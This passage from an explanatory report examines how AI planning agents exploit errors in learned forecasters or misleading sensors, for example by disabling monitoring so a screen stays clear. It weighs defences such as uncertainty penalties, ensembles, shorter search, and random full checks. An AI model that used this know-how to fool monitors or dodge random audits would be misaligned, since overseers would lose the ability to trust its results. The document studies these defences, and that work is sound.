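The corrections for random error do not help here. The forecast for the second plan is accurate, so combining it with a prior or asking a better forecaster would not reveal the problem. A more capable forecaster could make things worse by correctly identifying more plans that leave the screen clear.

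Christiano and his co-authors proposed eliciting the predictor's latent knowledge, meaning whatever its internal computations represent about the real state of the world. The overseer could then ask whether the services work instead of what the screen will show. In their 2023 paper, Hubinger and colleagues address the case where nobody has solved this problem. They think planning directly with a predictor would probably require some access to its latent knowledge, so they look for other uses.

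The MONA experiments with the camera tested a different remedy: removing the reward for what the camera later showed. Their success supports keeping the reward independent of the sensors, but it does not show how to build a forecaster that can predict what the sensors miss, because the experiments calculated approval with full knowledge of the grid world.

### Defences and their costs

The available defences address different parts of the problem.

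| Defence | Against errors in the forecasts | Against misleading sensors | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for uncertainty | Helps if the uncertainty estimate is good | Little help | Rejects good but unfamiliar plans |
| Several forecasters | Helps if their errors differ | Little help if they share the sensors | More computing and training data |
| Fewer candidates | Helps | Makes a bad plan less likely to appear | Misses better plans |
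| Data from actions taken | Helps | Helps only if the outcome data are sound | Some trials do damage |
| Occasional full observation | Helps | Helps | Slow and expensive checks |

#### Penalizing uncertainty

An overseer can subtract a multiple of the forecaster's uncertainty from each forecast. With a multiple of 1, the novel plan in the earlier example scores 22 − 8 = 14 and the familiar one scores 15 − 2 = 13. With a multiple of 2, the novel plan scores 6 and the familiar one 11, so the ranking reverses. The overseer has to choose the multiple carefully, because a large one can lead it to reject nearly every new idea.

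World-model researchers have built several methods on this principle. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) describes MOPO, which penalizes uncertain predictions, and MOReL, which discourages agents from entering uncertain regions. Wang and colleagues report that such methods have improved performance on benchmark tasks, but warn that these improvements do not show that the methods are physically safe. The penalty works only if estimated uncertainty is high where the model's predictions are wrong. In some settings, explicit uncertainty estimates were unreliable enough to reduce performance.

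An agent that deliberately looked for confident mistakes would be harder to stop than one that came across them by chance. Wang and colleagues note that success against random errors is not evidence of success against an adversary that adapts. Bengio and colleagues' worst-case estimates are more cautious, but also more likely to block harmless actions.

#### Using several forecasters

Averaging four forecasters with independent errors halves the spread of the errors. Among 100 equally good plans, the one with the highest average forecast would be overrated by 1.25 standard deviations of a single forecaster's error, instead of 2.5 with a single forecaster. But forecasters trained on the same records tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the overestimate falls only to about 2.0 standard deviations.

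Aouad and colleagues list ensembles of reward models among the methods that can reduce over-optimization. They cite a paper by Eisenstein and others whose title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

A second forecaster is also useful if the overseer keeps it out of the search. The overseer picks a plan using the first forecaster, then uses the second to estimate the plan's value. If the two forecasters' errors are independent, the second estimate is not inflated on average, because its errors did not influence the choice. This advantage disappears if the overseer keeps searching until both forecasts are favorable.

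#### Limiting the search

In the example with one harmful plan in 1,000, the overseer did better with 10 candidates than with 100. If the errors were harmless noise, the longer list would be better. When true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the chosen plan's true value averages about 1.8 with 100 candidates and 1.1 with 10. An overseer usually does not know which situation applies, but a short list is easier to justify when a mistake would be permanent.

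In training, developers can limit the search by keeping the new policy close to a trusted one, as Aouad and colleagues do with K. They can also shorten the planning horizon, though Wang and colleagues caution that this may leave out delayed hazards. For example, an agent that plans only a week ahead cannot exploit errors in a forecast of next year's audit, but it has no reason to prepare for the audit either.

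#### Learning from actions taken

Trying the actions the agent now prefers gives the forecaster the data it needs most. In the example of the rare server command, a single trial would expose the error. The agent may then find another error, so developers have to repeat the process.

*Beyond Conservatism* describes RECON, a method that keeps the deployed policy cautious while using separate real interaction to improve the world model. When exploring, it considers whether the effects of an action can be reversed. A company could likewise try new commands only on servers it can restore. This would not help with effects that take months to appear, because the agent could exploit an error in the world model for months before it was corrected.

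The records must also link each outcome to the action that caused it. Suppose an agent proposes deleting logs, but a guardrail compresses them instead, and the result is good. Compression caused that result, but a world model trained to associate it with the proposal would predict that deletion is safe.

#### Checking everything occasionally

When sensors may be misleading, the overseer needs an observation that the agent cannot influence. An engineer could restore a backup on a separate machine and test every service directly, whatever the monitoring screen showed. If the company ran this check after a random 5% of tasks, an agent that disabled the monitoring every time would have a 64% chance of being caught within 20 tasks and a 95% chance within 60.

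The company needs random checks to estimate how often the screen is wrong. It can also check the plans with the best forecasts, since selection concentrates the errors there. It can use the results in training, but only if the agent cannot tell which tasks will be checked.

Even a thorough check covers only what has happened by the time the engineer looks. It can show that a backup is broken, but not whether an auditor will need the deleted logs next spring.
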